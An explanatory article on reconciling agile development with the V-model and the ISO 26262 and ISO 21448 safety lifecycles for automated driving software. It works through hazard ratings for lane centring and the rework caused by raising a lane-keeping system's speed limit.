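# Agile and V-model development of safety-critical automated driving software

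## What are the V-model, the safety lifecycle and agile development?

Automated driving software steers, brakes and accelerates a car with little or no help from a driver. It is safety-critical, meaning that a mistake in it can injure people. Carmakers and their suppliers have long used the V-model, which pairs each level of specification with a level of integration and testing, and the industry's safety standards developed around it. Much of the rest of the software industry prefers agile development, which means building software in short iterations and revising requirements and priorities between them. Agile development also attracts carmakers and suppliers because automated driving involves frequent changes, machine-learned components and software updates after sale.

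### The V-model and the safety lifecycle

Engineers in Germany and the United States developed the V-model independently in the 1980s, the Germans for military software and the Americans for satellites and air traffic control. The model is named after its V-shaped diagram. The left arm runs down from what the whole product should do, through the requirements for its systems and software, to the design of individual pieces of code. Coding is at the bottom. Going up the right arm, engineers test the smallest pieces, join them, test the result, and finally try out the whole product. Each test on the right checks what was built against the specification at the same height on the left. Verification means comparing a product with its specification, and validation means checking whether it does what people need in the real world.

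For cars, the V-model appears in ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety, which was first published in 2011 and last fully revised in 2018. Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. *Introduction to the combined Application of Agile & Safety* (2021), a guide for software teams from the German Electrical and Electronic Manufacturers' Association (ZVEI), describes the V as the standard's reference model for product development. The safety lifecycle surrounds the V and includes all the safety activities that the standard requires, from first concept to the end of a product's service. Each activity produces work products, which are the documents and other results that count as evidence. For software alone, ZVEI's examples include a safety plan, requirement specifications, architecture and unit designs, verification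 reports and a report on whether the programming tools can be trusted.

ISO 26262 is a voluntary standard, but companies produce the documentation it calls for partly because of liability. Under German law, a manufacturer can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have detected given the state of the art when the product went on sale. ZVEI points out that established standards help to define that state of the art, so a company that followed ISO 26262 and can prove it has a much better defence in court.

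### One function, down the V and up again

Lane centring, which steers continuously to keep a car on its path within the lane, is a good example to follow through the V-model. Every automated motorway system needs it in some form. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), written for the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, applies the concept phase of ISO 26262 to a generic lane centring system.

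The work starts with an item definition, which states what the system is and where its boundary lies. Here the item consists of the sensors that detect the lane, the driver's controls, and a control module that computes a path and requests steering. The steering system that carries out the request is outside the item.

The definition must also specify how much of the driving the human still does. SAE International, an engineering standards body, distinguishes levels 0 to 5. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. At level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 it handles both, but the driver must watch the road at all times. Automated driving begins at level 3, where the system does the whole driving task within its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the road types, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed for. A level 3 driver may look away but must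 take over on request. Level 4 needs no driver within the ODD, and level 5 is not limited to an ODD.

Next comes the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), in which analysts find hazardous events and rate their risk. Becker and colleagues used two methods to find them. In a hazard and operability study, analysts go through each function and list the ways it could deviate from its intent. In systems-theoretic process analysis they treat the car as a set of control loops, and look for commands that would be dangerous if they came too late, too strongly or not at all. Five hazards came out:

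- the system steers too little and the car leaves its lane;
- it steers too much, with the same result;
- it drops out without warning;
- control passes badly between driver and system;
- it gets in the way of another system, such as stability control.

Analysts then rate each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S1, for light to moderate injuries, to S3, for life-threatening injuries. Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and measures how likely the car is to be in the relevant driving situation. Controllability runs from C1 to C3 and measures how hard it is for the people involved to avoid the harm by reacting in time.

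Take the first hazard on a divided highway at 100 to 130 km/h, in a level 2 car whose driver has stopped paying attention. The car runs off the road into something rigid, which gives S3. Cars spend more than a tenth of their operating time in such driving, which gives E4. The driver will probably not react in time, which gives C3. ISO 26262 has a table that turns each combination into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, which sets how rigorous development must be. The table has 36 cells, but it comes down to a sum:

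S + E + C = 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which means ASIL D.

A total of 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower gives QM (quality management), which means ordinary quality processes are enough. If the driver could easily have steered back (C1), the total would be 8 and the rating ASIL B, even though the crash would be just as severe, because an ASIL depends on more than severity. Each hazard takes the worst rating it receives in any driving situation, and Becker and colleagues considered 48 situations.

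Automation complicates the controllability rating. The study's analysts rated steering too little as ASIL B at level 1, and also at level 2 if the design keeps the driver engaged. They rated it ASIL D for a level 2 car that lets the driver's attention wander and for everything from level 3 up. They had seen reports of drivers misusing level 2 systems, and the research on reaction times varied widely. One study had found that distracted drivers steered about 0.7 seconds after an alert, while others suggested that drivers need about 10 seconds to refocus on the road. At 130 km/h, a car travels roughly 25 metres in 0.7 seconds and 360 metres in 10 seconds. The edition of ISO 26262 they used gave no clear guidance on rating controllability in automated vehicles, so they assumed the worst class for levels 4 and 5, where there may be no steering wheel. That seems reasonable, but another team could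 defend a different rating for a car with a good backup system.

Each hazard leads to a safety goal, a top-level safety requirement that carries the hazard's ASIL. Engineers then break the goals down into requirements for parts of the system. Becker and colleagues identified 53 ways components could fail and 1,005 distinct causes of unsafe commands, and from these derived 47 functional safety requirements, 20 of them for the control module. They also recorded which safety goals each requirement serves. Such a record is a trace link, which connects a requirement to the design, code, test or hazard it relates to.

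The table below follows one of their requirements, a limit on steering torque, down the V to code and back up. Their study stops at the concept phase, so some of the lower half of the V is invented. The figures of 3 newton metres and 10 milliseconds are made up for illustration.

| Level | Going down: specification | Coming up: test |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Safety goal: the system must not steer the car out of its lane by steering too much | Vehicle validation: simulate faults in a moving car and see whether it stays in its lane or reaches a safe state |
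| System | If the calculated torque exceeds the limit, go to a safe state and warn the driver | System integration test: connect the control module to real steering and display hardware, force an excessive value and look for both reactions |
| Software | Reject any value above 3 newton metres within 10 milliseconds and send a warning message | Software integration test: run the joined software and check the rejection, the message and the timing |
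| Unit | A function that compares one value with the limit | Unit test: feed it 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, and check that it rejects only the last |

Becker and colleagues proposed detailed tests for the top right-hand corner of the V. In one, the car is already off its path and heading for the edge of the lane when engineers cut power to the control module, short-circuit a lane sensor, or make the module request too little steering, as a software bug might. To pass, the system may hand back the steering at once if the driver is attentive, but may have to keep steering for a while if the driver is inattentive. The study leaves the number of seconds "to be determined".

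Carmakers also want to know whether a supplier really works in this way, so they use Automotive SPICE, a framework for evaluating and improving development processes. Its process areas follow the V closely, from requirements analysis down to unit design and back up through the matching tests. Assessors look at what a project does in practice, not just what the company's process manual says, and the framework leaves the choice of methods open. ZVEI treats compliance with Automotive SPICE as the necessary basis for ISO 26262, although the standard itself mentions it only as one example of a suitable framework. A good rating is evidence that a supplier works in an orderly way, but it does not show that the lane-centring function is safe.

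### When nothing is broken

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a shorted wire, a failed processor or a programming mistake. A car that relies on cameras and algorithms to interpret the road can also cause a crash when every part works as its designers intended. A second standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers this case. It defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", meaning that the specification left something out or that the system does not perform well enough.

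Two examples show the difference between functional safety and SOTIF. In the first, electromagnetic interference corrupts the speed signal on its way to the control module, which then calculates the wrong amount of steering, and the car leaves its lane. This is a functional safety failure, and the remedy is to detect the bad signal and react safely. In the second, the signal is fine but the lane markings have disappeared. A common strategy is to follow the car ahead until the markings return, but if that car is swerving, the automated car swerves too. This is a SOTIF failure because no component has failed and the software works as specified. The remedy is to change the function itself, for instance by checking the other car's path against landmarks along the road.

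The swerving car example comes from *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), which applies a 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448 to a generic level 3 motorway system. It lists 59 events that could exceed the limits of the system's sensors and algorithms, such as glare or covered lane markings, and 22 more that involve foreseeable misuse by the driver. For SOTIF hazards, analysts only ask whether the event could hurt someone and whether people could easily control it, and they assign no ASIL.

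In SOTIF work, engineers also sort scenarios, which are descriptions of traffic situations and how they develop, by whether the system handles them safely and whether the designers know about them. Scenarios that are both unsafe and unknown are the hard ones. Engineers look for them by analysis, simulation and driving, then change the design to deal with what they find. The industry experts whom Becker and colleagues interviewed for this later study doubted that anyone would ever find them all. The study was done on paper, without simulation or road tests, but this point does not depend on its details. If engineers keep discovering dangerous situations, they will have to keep adding requirements, however carefully they wrote the first set.

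### Agile development

Agile development starts from the expectation that requirements will change. Seventeen software developers gave it its name in 2001 with the Agile Manifesto, which sets out four values: individuals and interactions over processes and tools, working software over comprehensive documentation, customer collaboration over contract negotiation, and responding to change over following a plan. Its twelve accompanying principles include welcoming changed requirements, even late in development, and treating working software as the main measure of progress.

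According to ZVEI, agile teams still plan and document, although people sometimes assume they don't. They combine a rough long-term plan with a detailed short-term one, and cut documentation to the necessary minimum. In a safety project, that minimum depends heavily on ISO 26262.

The manifesto contains no working procedure. Scrum, one of the most widely applied agile methods, supplies one, with three roles:

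- The product owner decides what the product needs and keeps the product backlog, a ranked list of work. Its entries are mostly user stories, which are rough descriptions of something the software should do.
- The development team, of four to ten people in ZVEI's account, organises its own work and builds the software.
- The Scrum master looks after the process and clears obstacles out of the team's way.

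The team works in sprints, which are iterations of a fixed length, usually one to four weeks. At the start of a sprint, the team takes a subset of stories from the backlog. It meets briefly every day, and at the end it demonstrates the result to the product owner and other interested parties. In a separate meeting, the retrospective, team members discuss how to work better. A "definition of done" lists the conditions that a piece of work must meet before the team may call it finished. Ideally, each sprint ends with usable software. The product owner can then reorder the backlog based on what everyone has learned.

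Scrum organises people, and teams usually add technical practices such as continuous integration, in which developers merge their code into a shared version several times a day. Each merge triggers an automatic build and test run. Many of the tests are regression tests, which are earlier tests run again to check that a change has broken nothing. Developers therefore learn of a mistake within minutes or hours, while it is still easy to find. For safety-related software, ZVEI says that the output must not go straight into production cars and that the company must first evaluate how far it can trust the build and test tools.

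Test-driven development (TDD) changes the order of work at the bottom of the V, where the unit test usually follows the code. It has a cycle of three steps:

1. Write a small test for behaviour that does not exist yet, and watch it fail.
2. Write just enough code to make the test pass.
3. Tidy the code without changing what it does, which programmers call refactoring, and run the tests again.

For the torque limit, a developer would first write a test that supplies 3.1 newton metres and passes only if the software rejects the value. The test fails because there is no limit yet. The developer adds code to compare the torque with the limit, sees the test pass, cleans up the code, and goes on to a test for the warning message. Each cycle takes minutes, and the developer keeps every test as a regression test.

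### The apparent conflict

The V-model and agile development seem to treat requirements in opposite ways. Engineers using the V-model try to settle requirements early because designs, tests and a growing body of evidence depend on them, whereas a Scrum product owner may replace a requirement at the next sprint planning. ZVEI considers the conflict only apparent, provided that each sprint starts from specifications that are mature enough and nobody uses the resulting software for anything that its level of safety does not yet allow.

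The first condition is hard to meet. Suppose a team has spent a dozen sprints on lane centring for an attentive driver, and the product owner now wants drivers to be able to look away from the road. This adds only one user story to the backlog, but by the ratings of Becker and colleagues, it raises four of the five safety goals from ASIL B to ASIL D. The car also can no longer just hand the steering back to the driver after a fault.

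## Do the safety standards require development in a single pass?

The safety standards do not require development in a single pass. Under ISO 26262, a team may revise its hazard analysis, requirements or design as often as it needs to, and ISO 21448 includes iteration in its process. The lane-centring team may therefore take on the user story about drivers who look away, provided that it updates its safety evidence to match before the software goes on sale. Many engineers nevertheless treat ISO 26262 as a fixed sequence of stages, which is an easy mistake to make given how the standard is laid out.

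### The V in ISO 26262

The introduction to *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), the software part of ISO 26262, describes the whole series as "based upon a V-model as a reference process model". A reference model is one that a company can compare its own process with. ISO expects companies to have their own processes, since it intends them to build the safety activities into "a company-specific development framework".

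ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 2* (2018), which covers safety management, also describes several Vs that overlap in time. System development follows one V, and hardware and software each follow their own. Engineers update the interface between hardware and software as they develop both. Production planning starts during system development, and managers refine the safety plan until the company decides to release the product.

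One of the required checks can send a team back to the start. The controllability ratings in the HARA depend on assumptions about how people behave, which engineers must validate near the top of the V's right arm. If the analysts assumed that drivers would take back the steering within two seconds, but tests in a real car show that many take six, the ASIL may be too low, which puts everything that depends on it in doubt. A company that allowed only one pass could not act on that result.

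ISO 26262 does impose some order through prerequisites, which are work products from an earlier phase that engineers must have before they start the next one. For instance, they need software safety requirements before they can properly design the software architecture. But this rule leaves open how much of the product each pass covers. A team could specify, design, code and test the torque limit, and then do the same for the warning to the driver.

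### Tailoring the lifecycle

A company that claims compliance with ISO 26262 must meet every requirement unless one of two conditions holds. The first is that the company has tailored its safety activities to its circumstances and shown that the requirement does not apply. The second is that it has given a reason why not complying is acceptable and had that reason evaluated. Part 2 of the standard has separate rules for tailoring the lifecycle across all of a company's projects and the activities of a single project.

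Companies have more freedom over methods. Many of the standard's tables list methods and mark each as highly recommended, recommended or neutral for a given ASIL. A team may replace a recommended method with one that is not in the table if it explains how the replacement meets the underlying requirement.

The permission to repeat earlier stages is in clause 5.4.6.1 of Part 2, within the company-wide rules. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) cite this clause in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* when they acknowledge that engineers may, in principle, revisit earlier activities where necessary. The 2011 edition stated the permission more plainly in its lifecycle overview: "Tailoring of the safety lifecycle, including iterations of subphases, is allowed." ISO's marked-up comparison of the two editions shows that the overview now says only that the lifecycle "may be tailored". This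 deletion probably did not withdraw the permission, because clause 5.4.6.1 is still there and Part 6 still refers to the sequence of software activities "including iteration steps".

### What Part 6 allows agile teams to do

In a note in the 2018 edition of Part 6, ISO names agile methods and accepts that they "can also be suitable for the development of safety-related software". A team that tailors its safety activities to work this way has to consider the project-level tailoring rules in Part 2. It cannot use agile methods as a reason to omit safety measures or neglect the documentation and rigour that functional safety requires.

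ISO gives two examples. Test-driven development can improve the quality and testability of requirements. For instance, a developer who has to write a test for "the system must not steer too hard" will need a numerical limit. Continuous integration can help keep the stages of development consistent with each other and make regression tests easier. The automatic build can also analyse the code and produce documentation, and after a change the team can repeat the same steps and compare the results.

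Notes in ISO 26262 are guidance, not requirements. This has limited practical effect here, because the note's warning repeats duties that are binding elsewhere in the standard, and its encouragement confirms a freedom that companies already have through tailoring. An assessor would have no grounds for rejecting a project just because it used sprints, and a team could not use the note to excuse a missing work product.

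ISO also requires the software process to fit the surrounding hardware and system work, which limits software teams. For example, a new steering controller may take months to design and make, so teams cannot change the software that depends on it every two weeks without considering the hardware.

German suppliers had worked out a similar position before the 2018 edition. ZVEI's *Agile Prinzipien und ISO 26262* (2017) interprets each of the twelve agile principles for series production. Welcoming late changes means organising the project to handle them. Each request goes through a strict process in which the project assesses its effects and plans it into the backlog, so nobody can get a change simply by demanding it. Teams may pass on information by talking, but they must also document whatever matters to development. "Working" software must meet its specification, be robust and be protected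 against foreseeable misuse.

According to ZVEI, each delivery needs to be only as mature as its intended use requires, whether on a developer's bench, on a test track, in a public road test or in a customer's car. A team can therefore learn from an early version on a test track without claiming that it is ready for sale.

### The loop in ISO 21448

Repetition is central to ISO 21448, because engineers cannot know all of a function's weaknesses when they first specify it. ISO sets out the SOTIF activities in a flow chart, which works roughly like this:

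1. Engineers specify the function and its design, including the known limits of its sensors and algorithms.
2. They identify the hazards that the function could cause without any fault, and set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. A criterion might be a maximum rate of dangerous lane departures per hour of driving.
3. They look for weaknesses in the function and for triggering conditions, which are circumstances such as low sun that could turn a weakness into dangerous behaviour.
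4. If the risk is too high, they modify the function, update its specification and repeat the analysis.
5. Once the analysis gives an acceptable result, they test the function in known scenarios and search for unknown ones.
6. They compare the results with the acceptance criteria. If the function falls short, they go back to step 4. If it meets the criteria, they can recommend it for release.

For the system that follows the car ahead when lane markings disappear, engineers could add a check of that car's path against roadside landmarks, or restrict the ODD to roads with clear markings. Either change alters the specification, so they have to start the analysis again. The landmark check might fail at roadworks where temporary barriers have replaced the usual landmarks, for example, which could require another round of changes and analysis.

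The standard does not specify how many rounds are needed. A simple function might pass at the first attempt, while a single round on a complicated one could last many months, so the loop is much less specific than a Scrum sprint. The loop also continues after sale. Loba and colleagues point out that manufacturers must be able to update the function if new risks appear in service.

### Newer standards for automated driving

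Three newer documents deal more directly with automated driving or artificial intelligence. UL 4600, from the American body UL Standards & Engagement, covers the safety evaluation of autonomous products. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. According to Loba and colleagues, all three involve a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence meant to show that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

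On iteration, these documents mostly address when to write this argument. Loba and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Hobbs, Diemert and Joyce, who say a company could read ISO 26262 as leaving the safety case until just before deployment, but UL 4600 as making it the basis for developing the product. UL 4600 also includes safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim in the safety case still holds. One indicator might be how often an automated truck fails to recognise heavy snowfall that lies outside its ODD. If the truck misses it too often, engineers may have to change the sensors or narrow the ODD, and revise the argument to match.

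Under ISO/PAS 8800, work on the safety argument continues throughout the life of the AI system, partly because some operating conditions could invalidate it. For ISO/TS 5083, Loba and colleagues emphasise safety by design, in which engineers analyse safety early rather than relying on more tests at the end. These points make it harder to defend a process in which specialists collect the documents at the end of a project and write the safety argument around them, though they don't set how long an iteration should last.

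Automotive SPICE does not prescribe an order of work either, even though its process areas follow the V. Each project must define a lifecycle that suits its scope and complexity. The current version, 4.0, dates from November 2023. Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update*, a July 2026 post by a training firm, describes how this version replaced much of the "testing" in its terminology with "verification", so that reviews and inspections also count. Omnex also lists a one-day extension course on agile development for assessors, which implies that agile projects can pass an assessment.

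### Why companies still see a single pass

Loba and colleagues believe that the industry mostly sees the stages of ISO 26262 as consecutive, and that the V encourages this view. Its shape has a beginning and an end, which suggests that engineers know the requirements when development starts and gives little hint of how often they will have to change them. Loba and colleagues come from the Technical University of Braunschweig, KTH in Stockholm, the truck maker TRATON and Volkswagen's mobility company, MOIA.

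They draw on their own experience and did not survey the industry. Ward (2024), head of functional safety at the British engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, has a similar impression. In *Developments in ISO 26262*, he reports "tick box" mentalities, although he describes the standard as a framework for what companies need to do and not necessarily how. These two accounts are enough to take the problem seriously, but we can't tell from them what share of companies work this way.

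The sequential reading can do harm even when a company produces every document on time. If engineers gather evidence before they construct the argument, they tend to build the argument around whatever they have and may overlook what is missing. Loba and colleagues relate this bias to severe accidents, citing the official review of the loss of Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board.

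They prefer a process with two loops, taken from earlier work by Graubohm and Maurer. In the outer loop, the team repeats the whole process and produces a more mature result each time. In the inner loop, it changes the aims of the function when it finds that no satisfactory safety concept is possible. For lane centring, the team might discover that, after a fault, the car cannot keep steering safely long enough for an inattentive driver to respond. The team could then limit the function to lower speeds before anyone writes much code. Each return to an earlier stage still takes extra work, but it is usually better to discover an infeasible requirement on paper than in a finished car.

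The V-model is probably not the only reason people read the standard as requiring sequential development. Hardware lead times and the standard's own prerequisites also encourage that reading.

### The third edition of ISO 26262

The 2018 edition is still current. ISO confirmed Part 6 in 2024 and has marked it for revision. Work on the new Part 2 began on 21 October 2024, according to the *Road vehicles* project page of DIN, the German standards institute.

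Forecasts of the publication date differ. In January 2024, Ward expected publication in the fourth quarter of 2027, and UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) also gave 2027. Omnex later predicted that the draft international standard, which national standards bodies vote on, would come out in the fourth quarter of 2027 and the final standard in the second quarter of 2028.

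Voting has begun about a year earlier than Omnex expected. According to the Serbian standards institute's catalogue, 12-week ballots on Parts 8 and 10 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* opened on 14 October 2026, so they should close in early January 2027. The status of Part 6 is less clear. DIN still listed it as a working draft in June 2026, and Omnex reports that it had attracted about 300 comments, more than any other part. Publication in 2027 now looks plausible, although ISO still has to deal with the comments on the drafts.

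UL Solutions expects the new edition to adapt Part 6 to machine learning. Ward asks how companies should define an "item" when one central computer runs many functions that used to have separate controllers. Neither Ward nor Omnex lists iteration among the issues for the revision, so a major change to the rules on repeating earlier stages seems unlikely. However, DIN lists Part 3, which contains the HARA, as "Product development at the item level" instead of the 2018 title, "Concept phase". The new title may weaken the impression that teams finish hazard analysis early and don't return to it.

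The drafts of Parts 8 and 10 exempt systems already under development when the new edition comes out, as the 2018 edition did. A lane-centring project that starts in early 2027 could therefore finish under the 2018 rules.

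## What must be redone when a requirement changes?

A team that returns to an earlier stage must redo whatever depended on the old result. The amount of work depends mostly on how far up the V the change reaches, and much less on how much code it alters. Fixing a bug inside one software unit may take a few new tests and a review. Raising the top speed of an automated driving function may change only one number in the code, but it can require the team to revisit the hazard analysis, the choice of sensors and most of the test plan.

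### From change request to renewed review

Part 8 of ISO 26262 covers change management. In a typical project, a change goes through roughly these steps:

1. Someone files a change request that states what should change and why.
2. Engineers carry out an impact analysis. They follow the trace links from the affected requirement to find every work product that the change could make wrong.
3. Managers accept, reject or postpone the request once they know the likely cost and risk.
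4. If the change affects what the function does or where it operates, analysts revise the HARA, and engineers update the safety goals and requirements.
5. Developers change the design and the code.
6. Testers write new tests where necessary and select the regression tests that cover the affected parts.
7. Reviewers check the revised work products again, and safety engineers update the safety case.

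Safety depends on how components interact, as Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) point out in *The DevSafeOps Dilemma*, a review of the literature on frequent software releases for automated driving. The impact analysis therefore has to cover the whole system, including the hardware, even when only software changes. For a new or altered feature, the analysis starts with the hazards under both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Each new hazard needs at least one safety goal or, under ISO 21448, an acceptance criterion and a validation target, such as a number of test hours without dangerous behaviour. The team then works down to the most detailed requirements.

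Older safety analyses can also go out of date without anyone noticing. Engineers often use several methods, such as fault tree analysis, which works back from a dangerous event to its possible causes, and failure mode and effects analysis, which starts with a component's failure and works out its consequences. According to Nouri and colleagues, engineers usually do these analyses separately and by hand, so they may update one after a change and forget the other.

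### Raising the top speed from 60 to 130 km/h

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the approval rules for automated lane keeping systems, which do the whole driving task on roads with a physical barrier between directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. The original text limited these systems to 60 km/h, which suits traffic jams. The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted a limit of 130 km/h in June 2022, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments* (2022), an entry on a site that tracks vehicle rules. The new limit came into force on 4 January 2023. Suppose a carmaker already sells a 60 km/h system and its product owner now asks for 130 km/h.

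The first thing to work out is how far the car travels before it stops. If *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the braking deceleration, the stopping distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*.

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², this gives:

- at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s): 8.33 + 23.15 ≈ 31.5 metres;
- at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s): 18.06 + 108.67 ≈ 126.7 metres.

The speed slightly more than doubles, but the stopping distance quadruples because the braking part grows with the square of the speed.

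The car must recognise an obstacle from at least its stopping distance away. The regulation assumes gentler braking, at 5 m/s², and requires a forward detection range of at least 46 metres for a top speed of 60 km/h and 150 metres for 130 km/h. With a half-second reaction time, the stopping distances are 36 and 148 metres, which leaves a margin of 10 metres at 60 km/h but only 2 metres at 130 km/h. The detection range must also hold for the life of the system, despite wear and ageing, so a new sensor needs a range of more than 150 metres.

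Software cannot make up for a sensor whose range is too short. If the car kept a 46-metre sensor and drove at 130 km/h, it would have 28 metres left to brake after the half-second reaction time. Braking at 6 m/s², it would still hit a stationary obstacle at about 112 km/h.

If the system's top speed exceeds 60 km/h, it must also be able to change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, which the car performs on its own if the driver ignores a request to take over or something serious fails. This is probably because a stopped car is in much more danger in the middle lane of a fast motorway than in a traffic jam. Raising the top speed from 60 to 61 km/h could therefore require more work than raising it from 100 to 110.

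To change lanes, the car needs to sense traffic beside and behind it. If its rear sensors detect nothing, it must assume that a vehicle just out of range is approaching at 160 km/h on a motorway with a limit of 130 km/h. It must also aim not to make that vehicle brake harder than 3.7 m/s². A car that has slowed to 80 km/h and is moving into a slower lane therefore needs about 87 metres of clear view to the rear, if the other driver starts braking 0.4 seconds into the manoeuvre. A traffic-jam system that never left its lane may not have had a long-range rear sensor.

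The item definition must therefore change, and with it the HARA. Analysts have to add hazards such as moving into the path of a faster vehicle, and rate the old ones again. As an invented example, suppose they had rated a failure to brake for slower traffic in a jam as S2, E4 and C3, which adds up to 9, or ASIL C. At 130 km/h the same failure could easily be life-threatening, so the severity rises to S3, the total to 10 and the rating to ASIL D. The higher ASIL then applies to the requirements derived from that safety goal, including those for parts of the software that nobody intended to change.

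A hazard already rated ASIL D cannot be rated higher, but its requirements may still become harder to meet. If a fault steers the car into an unintended curve, the sideways acceleration is *v*² divided by the curve's radius, so for the same curve it is 4.7 times as high at 130 km/h as at 60 km/h. If the fault causes 1 m/s² at 60 km/h and the wheels are 0.8 metres from the lane marking, the car crosses the marking after about 1.3 seconds, compared with about 0.6 seconds at 130 km/h. A torque limit and a reaction time that were adequate for traffic jams may therefore be far too large for an open motorway.

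The table shows how some of the requirements for a passenger car change.

| | Top speed of 60 km/h | Top speed of 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance (0.5 s, 6 m/s²) | 31.5 m | 126.7 m |
| Minimum forward detection range | 46 m | 150 m |
| Distance to the car ahead | Fixed by a formula: 26.7 m at 60 km/h | Above 60 km/h, each country's traffic rules apply |
| Pedestrian crossing in plain view | The car must avoid the collision | Above 60 km/h, the car must use strategies that make a collision less likely |
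| Lane change in a minimum risk manoeuvre | Not required | The system must be capable of it |

Under the pedestrian rule, tests at speeds up to 60 km/h have a clear result, because the car either hits the dummy or does not. Above that speed, testers and the carmaker have to agree on what counts as a good enough strategy before they can write the test.

Some requirements need new tests even when their wording doesn't change. When another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment exceeds the speed difference divided by 12 m/s², plus 0.35 seconds. For a car at 60 km/h and a lorry cutting in at 40 km/h, the threshold is 0.8 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres. For a car at 130 km/h and a lorry at 80 km/h, it is 1.5 seconds, or 21 metres. A test suite written for traffic jams would not include the second scenario, even though the same formula covers both.

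Other effects are easy to overlook. The car's data recorder must log when a lane change starts and ends, so changing a requirement about speed also changes a requirement for the recorder. An engineer who searched the specification for the word "speed" would miss this, but could find it by following trace links from the lane-change function. By contrast, the check that the driver is in the seat and wearing a seat belt probably needs only its existing regression tests.

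### A fix inside one software unit

By contrast, a bug in the torque check from the earlier lane-centring example would mean that only the code was wrong, not the requirement. The unit should reject any steering torque above 3 newton metres. If steering to the left gives positive values and steering to the right gives negative ones, a developer who forgets to account for the sign could write a check that rejects 3.1 but accepts −3.1.

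The developer writes a test for −3.1, sees it fail, corrects the comparison and runs the unit tests again. Testers repeat the software integration tests, including the check that the unit reacts within 10 milliseconds. They should also repeat the system test with excessive torque in both directions, since the earlier version evidently covered only one. A reviewer checks the changes. The safety goal, the ASIL, the sensors and the requirement do not change.

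The team can stop there only because the unit still does what the rest of the system needs from it. Engineers sometimes record this in a safety contract, which states what a component guarantees and what it assumes about its surroundings. Nouri and colleagues report that a change which leaves the contract intact does not affect the safety of the whole item. If the corrected unit took 12 milliseconds, it would break its contract, and the team would have to examine the level above. This works only if the contract includes everything other components rely on, and formal contracts are difficult to write.

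Updating the safety case after a bug fix can take up to two weeks, according to one estimate that Nouri and colleagues cite. That could be longer than the sprint in which the developer fixed the bug.

An equally small code change can also require much more rework. To raise the limit from 3.0 to 3.5 newton metres, a developer would edit only one constant. But the limit comes from a safety goal, so engineers would have to show again that a car with a steering fault stays in its lane, which may require tests in a moving car.

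### Why the requirements keep changing

Some changes come from outside the project. *Model-based Analysis and Specification of Functional Requirements and Tests* (Wiecher, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from KOSTAL, a German supplier of on-board chargers for electric cars. A charging function has to work with power grids, charging stations and phone apps that other organisations develop on their own schedules. Any update to these systems can change what the charger must do, and engineers still analyse the consequences mostly by hand.

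Regulators can also change requirements during a project. The speed limit for lane-keeping systems, for example, rose from 60 to 130 km/h. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the same UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. Under GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026), Regulation 157 would no longer apply to lane-keeping systems approved under the new rules.

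In automated driving, though, much of the change comes from the design work itself. In *Besondere Anforderungen des automatisierten Fahrens an den Entwurf*, a handbook chapter on designing automated vehicles, Graubohm and Maurer (2024) explain that engineers can develop a safety concept only for functions that are already specified. The safety concept then adds requirements and may force changes to any of the existing ones, including the description of what the vehicle is for. With driver assistance, engineers could mostly rely on the human to deal with the unexpected. Without that fallback, they need extra sensors, actuators and algorithms to keep the vehicle safe, and these may cost so much that the company has to scale down the function.

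Graubohm and Maurer developed the two-loop process that Loba and colleagues prefer. It begins with ideas and use cases, which engineers turn into an item definition. Analysts then identify the hazards, and the team develops a safety concept that does not yet depend on particular technology. The company next checks whether the function would still find buyers with all its safety restrictions. After this check, engineers write the functional requirements, choose sensors and computers, and build and test a prototype. The results go into the next round.

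The inner loop, called concept iteration, is the most useful part of this process, because the team can change its aims while it has spent money mainly on discussion and documents. Building and testing prototypes costs many times more. The team can also change its aims when engineers choose the technology. If no known sensor has the required range, the project returns to the concept phase without building anything. In the speed example, a carmaker that could not get reliable detection beyond 90 metres might settle for a top speed of 100 km/h, for which the regulation requires a range of 90 metres.

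The main case is aFAS, a German research project that ended in 2018 and built a driverless truck to protect motorway workers. The truck drives slowly along the hard shoulder behind a work vehicle and warns traffic, a job in which inattentive motorists can seriously injure a human driver. The team originally wanted the truck to move briefly into the right-hand lane to get around obstacles on the hard shoulder. The hazard analysis showed how dangerous this would be in moving traffic, and the project had no time to develop the necessary safeguards. Allowing the manoeuvre would also have ruled out a simple safety rule, that the truck must never cross the line into the traffic lane. The team dropped the use case, corrected the item definition and completed the hazard analysis with 17 safety goals.

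At 60 km/h, a lane-keeping car can have a simple rule against leaving its lane. At 130 km/h, it needs to be able to change lanes to reach a safe place, so the engineers have to replace that rule with a much more complicated assessment of the traffic around the car.

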